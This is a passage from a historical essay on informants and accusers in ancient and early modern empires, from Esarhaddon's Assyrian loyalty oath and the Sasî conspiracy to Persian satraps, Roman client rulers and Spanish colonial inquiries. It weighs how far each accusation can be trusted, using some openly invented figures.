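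The duty to report plots was much older, appearing in Near Eastern treaties from the third millennium BC onward (Tushingham, 2024, *Creating an Empire of Informers*). The Hittites, to whom Aziru defected, put it in their treaties with vassals. In the thirteenth century BC, for instance, Alaksandu of Wilusa, in western Anatolia, had to write to the Hittite king if he heard that a neighbouring land was planning to revolt. King Esarhaddon of Assyria (680–669 BC) extended the duty from vassal rulers to the whole population.

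He had good reason to worry about plots. His father, Sennacherib, had dropped another son, Urdu-Mullissi, as heir and chosen Esarhaddon instead. In 681 BC Sennacherib was murdered, and most historians blame Urdu-Mullissi and a brother, though a few suspect Esarhaddon. Somebody had tried to warn the king, according to a letter published in volume 18 of State Archives of Assyria as number 100 (SAA 18 100), from which Simo Parpola reconstructed the story in 1980. A man who knew of the plot asked for an audience. Two officials covered his face, as custom required, and led him to Urdu-Mullissi. Thinking he was speaking to Sennacherib, the man said that Urdu-Mullissi planned to kill the king, and Urdu-Mullissi had him put to death.

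### What people swore in 672 BC

In the spring of 672 BC, Esarhaddon named his son Ashurbanipal heir to Assyria and an older son, Shamash-shumu-ukin, heir to Babylon. He had the empire swear to uphold the arrangement. In a chapter of *Writing Neo-Assyrian History*, edited by Lanfranchi, Mattila and Rollinger (2019), Radner estimates that scribes had to produce at least 110 copies of the treaty. In 2009 archaeologists found one at Kullania, a provincial capital in what is now southern Turkey. It binds the governor, his deputy, the scribes, the cavalrymen, the craftsmen and everyone else under the governor's authority, including people not yet born.

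The oath required anyone who heard an "improper, unsuitable or unseemly word" about Ashurbanipal's kingship to tell him. The scribes listed the likely speakers, beginning with his brothers, uncles and cousins, followed by magnates and governors, courtiers, scholars and finally "any human being at all". The governors swore the oath too, so each had promised to report the others.

A second list adds prophets, Ashurbanipal's allies as well as his enemies, and, with no exemption for family, "your brothers, your sons, your daughters". Tushingham thinks Judean writers adapted this duty in Deuteronomy 13, which forbids Israelites to shield even a brother, child or wife who urges them to worship other gods.

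Anyone who heard treasonous talk had to report it. If plotters tried to recruit someone, he had to seize them and bring them to Ashurbanipal, or kill them if he could. If he was too weak for that, he had to inform Ashurbanipal and help him catch them. Anyone in contact with rebels had to report what he heard, whether it was "favourable or unfavourable", so he could not excuse his silence by saying the conversation had seemed harmless.

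The reporting clauses set no deadline, so an informant who had waited a month could not be sure he had reported in time. They also set no human penalty for silence, leaving punishment to the gods. The gods' curses take up about 250 of the treaty's 670 lines and apply to every breach, so somebody who concealed a plot faced the same curses as somebody who joined one. The moon god would give oath-breakers a skin disease and drive them out of society: "Like wild donkeys and gazelles you shall roam the steppe." In the Kullania copy, a goddess of the Philistine city of Ekron sends a worm. Other curses fall on the oath-breaker's brothers, sons and daughters.

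### Letters from informants

Mikko Luukko and Greta Van Buylaere published Esarhaddon's political correspondence in 2002, as volume 16 of the State Archives of Assyria. Some of the letter writers accuse men they worked with. Itti-Shamash-balatu, the king's delegate in the Phoenician island city of Arwad, writes that the local ruler is diverting ships from the Assyrian harbour to his own (SAA 16 127). The charge is plausible, and other people in the port could have confirmed or denied it. Other charges were much harder to assess. An anonymous informer accuses several people in Guzana, in northern Syria, and adds that their women bring the moon down from the sky (SAA 16 63). Anonymity protected the informer from the people he accused. But if the king didn't know who he was, the king could not question him, and the informer could not prove that he had done his duty if he was later accused of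 staying silent.

Another writer denounces a goldsmith in the queen's household for hiring a Babylonian to teach his son divination (SAA 16 65). The charge may have been serious, because Assyrian kings relied on omens to learn what the gods wanted, and a private person who could read them might find divine support for a rival. A cautious person under an oath as broad as Esarhaddon's would report the lessons even if he thought them harmless.

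It is hard to tell how many of these people wrote because of the oath. One letter, SAA 16 126, quotes the treaty word for word. Tushingham finds far more references to the treaty in letters from the provinces than in those from Esarhaddon's closest advisers. Only two surviving letters from these advisers mention it. One is from Adad-shumu-usur, the king's personal healer and ritual expert (SAA 10 199), who passes on a message from a man whose name is lost. According to this man, a god had warned, "If you do not tell, you will die." The man's mother was supposed to take the message to the palace. She instead told an acquaintance and his wife and sister, none of them reported it, and all of them died. The man spoke up only when the king was recovering from an illness.

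His account explains the delay and blames people who could no longer answer. Adad-shumu-usur was protecting himself too. He reminds the king that the treaty covers anyone who hears something and does not inform him, and suggests summoning the man for questioning. He met his obligation by passing on the story at once, and he avoided vouching for it by leaving the king to judge it. The message is lost, so historians cannot tell whether it was important.

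### The reports about Sasî

The treaty was barely a year old when a serious conspiracy began. Early in 671 BC, on his way to invade Egypt, Esarhaddon stopped at Harran, a western city with a famous temple of the moon god. A prophecy there promised him victory, and that summer his army took Memphis. Then a woman near Harran began delivering a message from the god Nusku: "Kingship belongs to Sasî. I shall destroy the name and the seed of Sennacherib!"

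The prophecy is known because a man called Nabu-rehtu-usur reported it to the king (SAA 16 59). He urged Esarhaddon to have the woman's household questioned and to have diviners consult the gods about her. According to other letters, Sasî had supporters around Harran, in central Assyria and in Babylonia. According to a letter from the city of Assur, which Eckart Frahm published in 2010, the city's overseer dreamed that a child rose from a tomb and handed him a staff. Frahm connects this with the same conspiracy.

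The most revealing letter comes from a diviner named Kudurru (SAA 10 179), though the tablet is broken and editors have restored parts of it. He tells King Esarhaddon that conspirators took him to a temple of the moon god and made him divine whether the chief eunuch, one of the most powerful men at court, would take the kingship. Kudurru told them yes. He now assures the king that the divination was a fraud and that he was thinking only of staying alive. He says he is writing because he fears the king will hear of it and kill him.

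Kudurru is unlikely to have invented the session at the temple, since it incriminated him, so the letter is good evidence that somebody asked the question. His claim that he faked the answer is much weaker evidence, because he would have said the same if he had been a willing accomplice. He also gives no sign that he would have written if he had been sure nobody would find out.

Radner writes that the king never received more denunciations than in these months, and that they were full of declarations of loyalty and love. Esarhaddon did not act at first. Around the end of 671 BC he went into hiding for a hundred days while a substitute sat on the throne. The ritual was meant to redirect a predicted death onto the substitute, whom the Assyrians then killed. Afterward, Esarhaddon moved against the conspirators. Radner infers from the order of events that he had been waiting and gathering information.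 This may be right, but kings usually performed the ritual in response to an eclipse or other bad omen, so he might have withdrawn even without a plot.

Two Babylonian chronicles record that in 670 BC the king "killed many of his magnates in Assyria with the sword". They give no names, numbers or charges. Government was clearly disrupted, because for the first months of the new year there was no official in the post that, by Assyrian custom, gave the year its name. Radner also links the executions to the destruction of a house at Burmarina and a building at Sam'al, both in the general area of Harran. This link is much less secure, because the latest dated tablets from these buildings, from 673 and 676 BC, show only that the buildings were destroyed some time after those dates.

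### Who was guilty

Nobody knows who Sasî was. Radner argues that he must have belonged to the royal family, since Assyrians would not have considered anyone else for the throne. Because the prophecy condemned only Sennacherib's line, she suggests that he descended from Sennacherib's father, Sargon II. Martti Nissinen has suggested that Sasî may have played a double role, partly because the name also belongs to an official in apparently good standing. Radner finds this reconstruction too convoluted and points out that the name was common. No surviving source records what became of Sasî or the prophetess, but Radner thinks both were probably executed.

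Historians also disagree about what the chief eunuch wanted. Radner reads Kudurru's letter as meaning that the chief eunuch planned to put Sasî on the throne, not to take it himself. This reading fits the prophecy better than the literal wording of the question, though she acknowledges that a later chief eunuch made himself king. For most of the magnates who died, historians have neither the accusation nor any defence. Esarhaddon's inscriptions never mention the plot, so historians cannot tell how many of the dead had supported Sasî and how many had merely been named in a letter.

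Esarhaddon could find out more than historians can. He could summon informants, seize the prophetess and compare letters from different regions. Matching reports from Harran and Babylonia supported each other if the writers had learned of the plot separately, but once the prophecy was common knowledge, many of them could have been repeating it. He also had diviners ask the sun god whether particular officials were loyal and read the answer in a sheep's organs. A sheep's liver is equally likely to look unfavorable whether the official is guilty or innocent. At best the answer reflected what the diviner already thought, and Kudurru had just admitted giving men who frightened him the answer they wanted.

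### The effect of punishing silence

A penalty for silence gives people a reason to report anything that might later look like a plot, even if they think it is harmless. Suppose that officials overhear 220 suspicious remarks in a year, 20 from real plotters and 200 from people who are only grumbling. If silence carries no penalty, they might report half of the plotters' remarks and a tenth of the grumblers', so the king receives 30 reports, a third of them about real plots. If silence can mean death, they might report 19 of the 20 and 150 of the 200. The king then hears about nearly every plot, but only 11% of his 169 reports concern one. The likelihood ratio of a report, which compares the chance that a plotter's remark is reported with the chance that a grumbler's is, falls from 5 to about 1.3. These figures are invented, but reports become less reliable whenever fear of punishment increases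 reporting of innocent talk by a larger proportion than reporting of real plots. Eighteenth-century Chinese governors faced a similar pressure when their emperor demanded that they find culprits.

This may work well for a king who can investigate 169 reports and must not miss a single assassin. But if he acts on the reports without checking them, most of the people he punishes will be innocent.

The duty to denounce also affects when people report. A man who stays silent is in danger only if the king learns of the plot from someone else and finds out that he knew. He can wait while the plot is secret, but once it is widely known he has to write before others name him. This may partly explain why so many letters were sent in 671 BC, when Sasî's followers were making little effort to hide. If so, the oath produced the most reports when the king needed them least, since he could easily have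 learned of the plot by other means.

Radner gives the oath some credit for Esarhaddon's survival, since he learned of the plot from subjects who had sworn to report such things. But his father, Sennacherib, was killed even though, according to Tushingham, a surviving version of his own succession treaty also obliged people to report to him. Radner points out that Sennacherib's killers were a small group working in strict secrecy, whereas Sasî's supporters believed that the gods had chosen him and hid much less, so Esarhaddon might have heard about them without any oath.

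The treaty also offered little protection against malicious informants. Several clauses forbid slander within the royal family, but none punishes a false charge against an ordinary official. The *Story of Ahiqar*, an Aramaic tale set at Esarhaddon's court, is about this danger, and Tushingham treats it as a literary response to the treaty. Ahiqar, an old royal adviser, adopts his nephew and trains him as his successor. The nephew falsely accuses him of treason, and the king orders Ahiqar's death. Ahiqar survives only because the executioner, whose life he once saved, hides him.

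Esarhaddon's chief physician, Urdu-Nanaya, complained about the effect on loyal servants, writing in SAA 10 316 that the traitors, who had sworn the oath along with everyone else, made all other people hateful to the king, "smearing them like a tanner with the oil of fish". The court responded by adding two more ranks of officials to control who could enter the palace. This made it harder for an assassin to reach the king but also put more people in a position to intercept an informant, as two officials had done when somebody tried to warn Sennacherib.

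## Persian and Roman deputies as one another's accusers

Many of Esarhaddon's subjects informed because they were afraid to keep quiet. Later, in the Persian and Roman empires, some deputies also informed because they hoped to gain from a colleague's fall. Ancient writers describe three quarrels between such deputies in some detail, and each account favours one side.

### Tissaphernes accuses Cyrus

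The Persian king governed through satraps, who ran his provinces, collected tribute and raised troops. In 408 or 407 BC Darius II made his younger son Cyrus, then fifteen or sixteen, satrap of Lydia and two other provinces in what is now Turkey, and commander of the Persian forces there. The appointment demoted two experienced satraps, Tissaphernes and Pharnabazus. When Darius fell ill and summoned Cyrus to court, Cyrus still took Tissaphernes along "as a friend", according to Xenophon's *Anabasis*. Darius died, and Cyrus's elder brother became king as Artaxerxes II. Tissaphernes then told the new king that Cyrus was plotting against him. Artaxerxes arrested Cyrus and meant to execute him, but their mother, Parysatis, interceded and sent Cyrus back to his province.

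Xenophon calls the charge false, but he had served in Cyrus's army and admired him. Plutarch's *The Life of Artaxerxes*, written some five centuries later, reports that Tissaphernes produced a witness, a priest who had taught Cyrus as a boy. The priest said that Cyrus planned to hide in a sanctuary during his brother's initiation as king and kill him when he took off his robe. People believed the priest because they thought nobody in Persia was sorrier than he was that Cyrus had not become king. A witness who accuses a man he favours deserves more belief than a rival does, since he is less likely to accuse him falsely. But Tissaphernes brought the priest forward, and could have bribed or threatened him.

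Historians disagree about whether the plot was real. Rüdiger Schmitt, in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Cyrus the Younger*, accepts that it was, while Rop (2019), in *The Outbreak of the Rebellion of Cyrus the Younger*, is more doubtful. Tissaphernes had an obvious motive to invent or exaggerate, and some scholars think the sanctuary story was royal propaganda from after Cyrus's revolt. Rop also argues that the king is unlikely to have sent a proven traitor back to govern a province, and that Cyrus probably defended himself at a formal hearing. Rop's argument is a good reason to think that Tissaphernes failed to prove his case, though Cyrus may still have been guilty.

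Cyrus's later revolt does not settle whether the accusation was true either. According to Xenophon, he began planning to take the throne because he had been arrested and had resolved never to be in his brother's power again. If so, the accusation was false when it was made and led him to become disloyal.

### A quarrel that hid an army

Rop thinks Artaxerxes sent Cyrus home with a smaller allowance and without the supreme command, and gave the Greek cities on the Ionian coast to Tissaphernes. Cyrus now had Tissaphernes to his south and Pharnabazus to his north, and both had reason to report anything suspicious. Orontas, an officer loyal to the king, held the citadel in Cyrus's capital, Sardis, at least for a time.

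All the Ionian cities except Miletus went over to Cyrus. Tissaphernes killed or banished the people in Miletus who wanted to do the same. Cyrus took in the exiles and besieged the city by land and sea. He told his garrison commanders to hire as many good soldiers from southern Greece as they could, saying that Tissaphernes was plotting against their cities. He also wrote to Artaxerxes asking for the cities, and Parysatis supported him. Artaxerxes concluded that Cyrus was spending money on troops because he was at war with Tissaphernes. According to Xenophon, the king was "not at all displeased" that they were fighting, particularly because Cyrus kept sending him the tribute from the cities he had taken.

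Cyrus's feud with Tissaphernes was good cover for his revolt because it gave an innocent explanation for nearly everything the king might hear. A satrap might hire soldiers to fight his neighbour or to revolt, so Artaxerxes could learn little about Cyrus's intentions from news of the hiring. Complaints from Tissaphernes were no more useful, since he would have complained about anyone who took his cities. Plutarch adds that Cyrus wrote submissive letters and made countercharges against Tissaphernes. The king could therefore attribute the accusations from both sides to the quarrel, while the tribute, which he could count, gave him no cause for alarm.

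Cyrus used other local wars to hide the rest of his army. He gave 10,000 gold coins to Clearchus, a Spartan exile, who raised troops and fought the Thracians on the European side of the Hellespont. Cyrus also paid for 4,000 mercenaries in Thessaly, where a friend was struggling against political opponents.

In the spring of 401 BC Cyrus assembled his forces at Sardis, saying that he wanted to drive out the Pisidians, who had been troubling his province. By Xenophon's figures the Greeks at Sardis numbered about 8,100, and more joined later. Tissaphernes decided that this was far too large a force for the Pisidians and rode to tell the king, taking about 500 horsemen. His new charge was better than his old one because it rested on the size of the army, which others could check and a local campaign could not easily explain.

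Artaxerxes began to prepare for war, but Rop doubts that he simply believed Tissaphernes. Tissaphernes was an open enemy of Cyrus, his earlier accusation had failed, and Cyrus had fought the Pisidians before. In Rop's reconstruction, the king levied some troops and had a defensive trench dug near Babylon, but did not treat Cyrus as a rebel until Cyrus burned the palace of the governor of Syria. This was a sensible response to a doubtful accusation, because the precautions would have done little harm if it had proved false. It worked partly because Cyrus took about six months to reach Babylonia. Cyrus died in battle at Cunaxa that autumn, and Tissaphernes was promoted.

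### How much Artaxerxes knew

The historian Pierre Briant found the king's "strange blindness" hard to believe. He argued that Artaxerxes knew Cyrus was dangerous by 404 or 403 BC and ordered his western officials to fight him. Part of his evidence is a story that goes back to Ephorus, a Greek historian of the fourth century BC, in which the Athenian exile Alcibiades learns of Cyrus's plans and asks Pharnabazus for permission to go and warn the king. Pharnabazus refuses and sends his own messengers. When he hears that Alcibiades is going anyway, he has him killed to get sole credit. If the story is true, the two informants became rivals over who should tell the king, even though both wanted him to know the truth.

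Rop does not believe this story. Pharnabazus could have had the credit by taking Alcibiades to court as his witness, and Alcibiades had only hearsay to offer. Rop thinks Pharnabazus killed Alcibiades because Alcibiades was pursuing a journey that Pharnabazus had forbidden, and meant to insult him by asking a lesser ruler under his authority for permission instead. The killing also pleased Pharnabazus's friends in Sparta. After the revolt, however, it looked like help for Cyrus, and Rop suggests that the story began as Pharnabazus's excuse.

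Głogowski defends Briant in *Cyrus the Younger and his Persians* (2020). The ancient sources describe when the king learned that Cyrus was marching against him, but Głogowski points out that the king could have known much earlier that Cyrus was hostile. He also reads a sentence in Xenophon as meaning that the king had ordered Orontas to make war on Cyrus, whereas Rop reads it as meaning only that the king had appointed Orontas. Głogowski suggests that Cyrus used the pretexts to deceive his Persian followers as well as his Greek ones, since many who would help him recover his old position would not have marched against the king.

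If Głogowski is right, Artaxerxes was using his satraps' rivalry to contain a known enemy, but underestimated how far Cyrus would go. Either way, the king's informants gave him no clear warning of the march until the army had assembled. Rop notes that no western official had ever marched on the centre of the empire. Artaxerxes would have thought such a march very unlikely, and reports that fitted an ordinary feud equally well gave him little reason to change his mind.

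### Agrippa and the armour of Herod Antipas

Rome governed parts of the Near East through local rulers whom the emperor could appoint or remove. One of them, Herod Antipas, ruled Galilee and Perea, a district east of the Jordan, as tetrarch, a rank below king. His nephew Agrippa had once been so poor that he lived on Antipas's charity. Agrippa spent the last months of the emperor Tiberius's reign in prison because a servant had reported him for hoping that his friend Caligula would soon be emperor. Caligula succeeded Tiberius in AD 37 and made Agrippa a king.

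According to Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, Herodias, Antipas's wife and Agrippa's sister, could not bear this. She pressed her reluctant husband to ask for a crown as well, and in AD 39 the couple sailed to Italy. Agrippa sent a freedman after them with presents for the emperor and letters against Antipas. The freedman arrived while Antipas was with Caligula at Baiae, near Naples.

Agrippa alleged that Antipas had conspired against Tiberius with Sejanus, a powerful minister whom Tiberius had executed, and was now conspiring with the king of Parthia, Rome's great rival in the east. As proof, he said that Antipas had stored armour for 70,000 men. Caligula asked Antipas whether he had the armour. Antipas admitted it because too many people knew for him to deny it, and Caligula took the admission as sufficient proof that he intended to revolt. Caligula banished Antipas to Lyons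 and gave his territory and money to Agrippa. He offered to let Herodias keep her own property for the sake of Agrippa, her brother, but she chose to go with her husband, and Agrippa received her property too.

The admission established that the armour existed, but not whom Antipas meant to fight. Even if he was loyal, he would have had reason to store weapons, because he ruled on the edge of the empire and a neighbouring king, Aretas of the Nabataeans, had destroyed his army only a few years earlier. Letters to Parthia or a messenger's testimony would have been much stronger evidence of treason, and Josephus mentions neither. The armour was also weak evidence because Agrippa had chosen to cite it, and an accuser who wants a conviction can often find true facts that make an innocent man look bad.

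Agrippa had once been accused himself, on better grounds. While he was living in the household of the governor of Syria, his brother Aristobulus reported him for taking a bribe from the citizens of Damascus. The governor investigated, confirmed the offence itself, and broke with him.

Agrippa's reward makes his accusation harder to trust. Suppose that rivals with nothing to gain accuse half of the disloyal rulers and 5% of the loyal ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, so if one ruler in ten is disloyal, an accusation raises the probability of disloyalty to 53%. Then suppose the emperor gives accusers whatever the condemned man owned, and rivals respond by accusing 90% of the disloyal and 45% of the loyal. The ratio falls to 2, and an accusation raises the probability to only 18%. These figures are invented, but they show that an emperor who rewards accusers can hear about more real traitors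 and still have less reason to believe each accuser. He also encourages accusations against the rich, since a loyal ruler with good land is worth more to his accuser than a disloyal one with none. A false accusation is worth making if the likely prize outweighs the likely penalty for being caught, and Josephus mentions no penalty that Agrippa risked.

In *Agrippa I in Josephus*, Kushnir-Stein doubts much of this story. Josephus was seven when Agrippa died, and she argues that he relied on a source that favoured Agrippa. Blaming Herodias's envy drew attention away from how Agrippa had ruined relatives who once helped him. She also distrusts letters that arrive in the middle of an audience, and she leaves open whether the charges had any substance.

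In his earlier book, *The Jewish War*, Josephus gives a shorter version in which Caligula banishes Antipas to Spain. He adds that Agrippa had previously accused Antipas to Tiberius, who refused to listen. Kushnir-Stein thinks the charge about Sejanus may come from that earlier complaint. If so, Tiberius, the supposed victim of the conspiracy, had dismissed the charge, and Agrippa succeeded only when his friend Caligula was the judge. The historian Daniel Schwartz suspects that there was no earlier complaint and that Josephus put the accusation of AD 39 in the wrong place.

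### An inspector in Britain

The Roman emperor sent two senior officials to Britain. The governor commanded the army, and the procurator managed the emperor's finances. The procurator reported directly to the emperor, so the governor did not control all the news that reached Rome. In about AD 60 Boudica, queen of the Iceni, led a revolt that destroyed Colchester, London and St Albans. In his *Annals*, Tacitus partly blames the revolt on the greed of the procurator, Catus Decianus, who fled to Gaul. The governor, Suetonius Paulinus, defeated Boudica. He then ravaged the lands of tribes that had been hostile or neutral, while famine spread among the Britons.

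Catus's successor, Julius Classicianus, quarrelled with Paulinus. He wrote to Rome that the fighting would not end while Paulinus was governor, and he attributed Paulinus's defeats to perversity and his victories to luck. According to Tacitus, he also spread the view that the Britons should wait for a new governor, who would be merciful to those who surrendered. If he did, he helped make his own prediction come true, because tribes that expected better terms later had a reason to keep fighting.

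Tacitus, whose father-in-law, Agricola, had served under Paulinus, is hostile to Classicianus and presents his report as the product of a private feud. Yet in his biography of Agricola, Tacitus writes that many Britons stayed under arms because they feared Paulinus would treat them harshly if they surrendered, which is close to what Classicianus told Nero. Classicianus also had less to gain than Agrippa, because he could not hope to become governor of Britain, a post that went to former consuls. But he still had reasons to complain about Paulinus, since a procurator needed living taxpayers and complaints about the governor drew attention away from his own office's part in causing the revolt.

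Nero sent Polyclitus, a former slave who had become influential in the imperial household, to investigate. Polyclitus answered to neither official, which made him more independent than anyone already in the province. But Nero also hoped that he would reconcile the two men and get the rebels to accept peace, which gave Polyclitus a reason to report that things were going well. He travelled with a retinue so large that it burdened Italy and Gaul. The Britons laughed at a victorious army that obeyed a former slave, but he frightened the Roman troops in Britain, who may not have spoken freely to him about their general.

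Polyclitus sent back a favourable report, and Nero kept Paulinus in command. Tacitus records no finding on whether Paulinus's reprisals were prolonging the war, or whether Classicianus had encouraged the tribes to hold out. Paulinus later lost a few ships and their crews, and Nero ordered him to hand over his army to Petronius Turpilianus, who had just been consul. The loss was minor for a general who had saved the province, so Nero may have come to agree with Classicianus and waited for an excuse to replace Paulinus without humiliating him.

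Turpilianus left the Britons alone and they did not provoke him, which Tacitus scornfully calls inaction under "the honourable name of peace". The fighting ended under a new governor, as Classicianus had predicted. That counts somewhat in Classicianus's favour, although the tribes were starving and might soon have given up under Paulinus too.

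## Spanish America: open complaints and end-of-term inquiries

Nero sent Polyclitus to Britain to deal with a single quarrel. In the sixteenth century the Spanish Crown made such inquiries a regular part of governing its American territories, and let almost anyone supply the accusations. Settlers, friars, judges and Indigenous towns could write to the king about the officials above them. They usually wrote under their own names, whereas Qing officials later wrote to their emperor in secret. The hegemon was the king together with the Council of the Indies, a group of royal advisers in Spain who read the letters, drafted laws, proposed appointments and heard appeals.

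### Officials with overlapping powers

In New Spain, which covered much of present-day Mexico, the viceroy governed in the king's name and presided over the *audiencia*, a high court whose judges could also write to the king about him. Treasury officials kept the royal revenue in a chest with three locks and held one key each, so none could open it alone. In a defence document printed by García Icazbalceta in *Fragmento de la visita hecha a don Antonio de Mendoza*, the first viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, says he made these officials swear every Saturday that they had put everything they collected into the chest.

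The clergy knew the Indigenous towns best. *Coronado's Testimony in the Viceroy Mendoza Residencia* (Aiton and Rey, 1937) translates a sworn statement by the explorer Francisco Vázquez de Coronado, who had heard that Mendoza asked trustworthy friars to report what they saw. When people complained about a friar, Mendoza told the friar's superior, who handled the matter privately inside the monastery. This spared the Church embarrassment but presumably kept some complaints out of the letters to Spain.

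The system depended on letters getting through. Mendoza was later charged with inspecting the mail arriving in New Spain and withholding some of it. Coronado defended him, saying that he had once shown the viceroy an unsealed letter to a member of the Council and that Mendoza had refused to read it. But Coronado also mentioned that he normally sent his letters to Spain in the viceroy's mailbag. Anyone who wanted to complain about the viceroy would have had to find another way to send a letter.

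### The residencia

The *residencia* was an inquiry into an official's conduct at the end of his term. It came from Castile, and according to *Residencias de alcaldes mayores y corregidores*, the monarchy had strengthened it there shortly before bringing it to America.

Before taking office, an official usually had to find guarantors to put up a bond to cover any later fines. When his term ended, the Crown or the viceroy commissioned a judge, who had an edict read aloud in the main towns inviting anyone with a grievance to come forward within a set period. The official had to stay for the inquiry or leave an attorney. The judge questioned witnesses in private about whether the official had taken gifts, traded on the side or mistreated Indigenous people. Meanwhile, anyone who claimed the official had harmed them could sue him openly. People who brought formal charges generally had to post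 a bond, which they could lose if they failed to prove the charges, a risk Esarhaddon's informants had not faced.

The judge drew up a list of charges, and the official answered them and called his own witnesses. The judge then ruled on each charge. He could acquit the official, fine him, order him to repay money or bar him from office. The Council heard appeals in important cases.

The timing encouraged people to speak, because an official who had just lost his post was less able to retaliate, but it also meant that he could do years of damage first. The judge was often his successor. Álamo Martell (2015) describes the residencia of José Martínez de Salazar, governor of Buenos Aires and president of its audiencia, whose judge was the next governor, Andrés de Robles. The case ended in severe punishment. The offences may have deserved it, but Robles had a stake in the verdict. A new governor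 benefits if people think his predecessor was a thief, because he can blame any missing money on him. Or he may be lenient, because his own successor will judge him in a few years. The Council, which reviewed the case on appeal, was more independent than Robles, but it relied largely on the file he had compiled.

### The visita

The king could at any time order a *visita* into one official or a whole government. Sánchez Bella cites the jurist Prudencio Antonio Palacios, who called it a "secret and extraordinary" trial to distinguish it from the regular, public one. The officials normally stayed in their posts while a visitor from outside took secret testimony about them. The visitor then gave them a list of charges, collected their answers and sent everything to the Council for a decision.

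Secrecy mattered more here than in a residencia, because witnesses were accusing people who still governed them. Secrecy also made lying safer, since the accused could not easily challenge a witness he could not identify.

### Cortés and Mendoza

Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico for Spain, and Mendoza arrived in 1535 to govern it. They were friends at first but fell out over who had the right to explore the Pacific coast and the lands to the north. *Hernán Cortés* (Martínez, 1989) describes how Mendoza took control of the Pacific ports and seized Cortés's shipyard and all its ships. Cortés sailed to Spain to complain, and on 6 July 1543 he gave the Council a list of charges against the viceroy.

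Charles V had already chosen a visitor, Francisco Tello de Sandoval, an inquisitor from Toledo. According to the Real Academia de la Historia's *Francisco Tello de Sandoval*, he had no experience of government and refused to go until he received a seat on the Council. The seat gave him support at court, but it also made him a colleague of the men who would decide the case.

Tello landed in February 1544. The chronicle *Monarquía indiana* describes his visita as the first in New Spain since it had had a viceroy. He had also come to enforce the New Laws, which restricted the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a settler to tribute from Indigenous towns. The settlers were furious, and many warned of rebellion. Tello reluctantly suspended the most controversial laws with Mendoza's support, so for much of his visit he relied on Mendoza, whom he was supposed to be investigating.

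He presented 44 charges against Mendoza on 21 June 1546, more than two years after reaching Mexico City. Mendoza answered them one by one in the document that García Icazbalceta printed.

| Charge | Mendoza's answer |
|---|---|
| He allowed a killing in his presence | One man had accidentally wounded another in a fencing bout, and a court had cleared him |
| He ignored royal orders, including orders to give people posts | One applicant was already a candle-seller, apothecary, pastry cook and dancing teacher, and did not need a post |
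| He kept money, apparently meant for a guard of halberdiers | Nobody wanted to carry a halberd, and he supported more followers than the rules required |
| He cut the pay of district magistrates | The savings supported poor settlers, and Tello himself had praised the arrangement |

In several of these answers, Mendoza admits the basic fact but disputes what it means. Herod Antipas might have done the same if Caligula had let him explain the armour. The rules were also vague in places. Tello accused Mendoza of accepting gifts, but Rosenmüller (2019) points out in *Empire of Justice* that lawyers, theologians and ordinary people in the Spanish empire argued about where a gift ended and a bribe began.

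### The witnesses on each side

Mendoza's defence consisted of about 300 questions for his own witnesses, each setting out his version of events for them to confirm. In one group of questions, he attacked 15 people who had testified in secret. Tello had handed over their names only after a long argument.

According to Mendoza, eight of the 15 depended on Cortés. They had worked for him, represented him in court or married with his help. Another four, including the royal accountant, Rodrigo de Albornoz, came from two families linked by marriage. Albornoz resented Mendoza for not giving him richer towns. The other three had grudges too. One, Alonso Ortiz de Zúñiga, had lost the guardianship of a girl after the audiencia examined his accounts, and had supposedly sworn to do the viceroy and the judges all the harm he could. Mendoza also alleged that Cortés had offered witnesses money and written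 to tell them what was wanted. He said many had exaggerated because Tello had promised them that nobody would see their statements.

Mendoza made these claims in his own defence, and they fit some of the witnesses better than others. If the eight were following Cortés's instructions, their agreement adds almost nothing to Cortés's own complaint. But Albornoz had reported unfavourably on Cortés in the 1520s, and Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a member of the same family group, had testified in the residencia of Cortés that began in 1529. The two men may have changed sides, or disliked whoever was in charge, but they were not simply Cortés's men, so their testimony against Mendoza deserves somewhat more weight than he allowed.

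Mendoza's witnesses had interests too. Coronado had come to Mexico in Mendoza's retinue and, with his favour, become governor of New Galicia, a western province. He lost the post in 1544 after a residencia found him incompetent. He swore that he had no reason to be biased and answered many questions with "as the question states". He would probably have said the same whether Mendoza was guilty or innocent. He agreed that three of the hostile witnesses were servants and friends of Cortés, but gave no answer to the question about bribes.

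Coronado gave more information about his own expedition in search of rich cities to the north, which critics blamed for helping to provoke an Indigenous revolt in New Galicia. He said that he had summoned rebel leaders afterwards and questioned each one separately, in secret, through a sworn interpreter. Each told him that they had rebelled only because the devil had appeared and ordered them to kill the Christians. Separate questioning helps stop people from copying one another, but these leaders were all answering the governor whose expedition was under suspicion, and blaming it to his face would have been dangerous. Fear of him could have led them all to give the same answer.

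### The outcome

A month after Tello presented his charges, Mendoza's brother, Luis Hurtado de Mendoza, became president of the Council of the Indies. According to the University of New Mexico's *Francisco Tello de Sandoval*, the Council recalled Tello at Luis's insistence before he had finished. Tello reached the court in September 1547. Cortés died that December without seeing a verdict.

In May 1548 two of the viceroy's agents asked the Council to exclude Tello from the case. They claimed that he had told people on the voyage out that he was going to rescue a land that Mendoza had ruined. In September a commission of councillors barred him from taking part in the decision. The Council absolved Mendoza and reprimanded Tello, and the king sent Mendoza to govern Peru. The process had taken just over five years from Cortés's charges.

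Mendoza's absolution is weak evidence that he was innocent, since his brother presided over the court. The charges are not much better as evidence of guilt, given who supplied them. Tello had more reliable evidence when he could inspect something himself, because it didn't depend on what witnesses thought of the viceroy. For example, he examined the minting of coins and wrote a 68-page report on its errors.

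### Judges, settlers and the price of office

Tello came from outside, but the audiencia judges who supervised local officials from day to day lived among the people they judged, and the Crown tried to stop them from marrying into local families. In 1589 a later viceroy of New Spain, the Marquis of Villamanrique, sent a small army to Guadalajara to depose a judge who had married a woman from his own district. The townspeople resisted, and the army withdrew after the bishop mediated.

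It is hard to measure how much such ties mattered, because officials who colluded successfully left few complaints. The political scientist Jenny Guardado has measured it indirectly, using the prices that people paid for public posts. From 1673 to 1752 the Crown regularly sold the post of *corregidor*, or provincial governor, in Peru. In an invented example, a post pays 1,000 pesos a year for five years and somebody offers 12,000 for it. Unless he is paying for prestige, he must expect to make at least 7,000 pesos on top of his salary, which no official would admit. If bidders pay more for the same post when its supervisors are weaker, they probably expect to get away with more.

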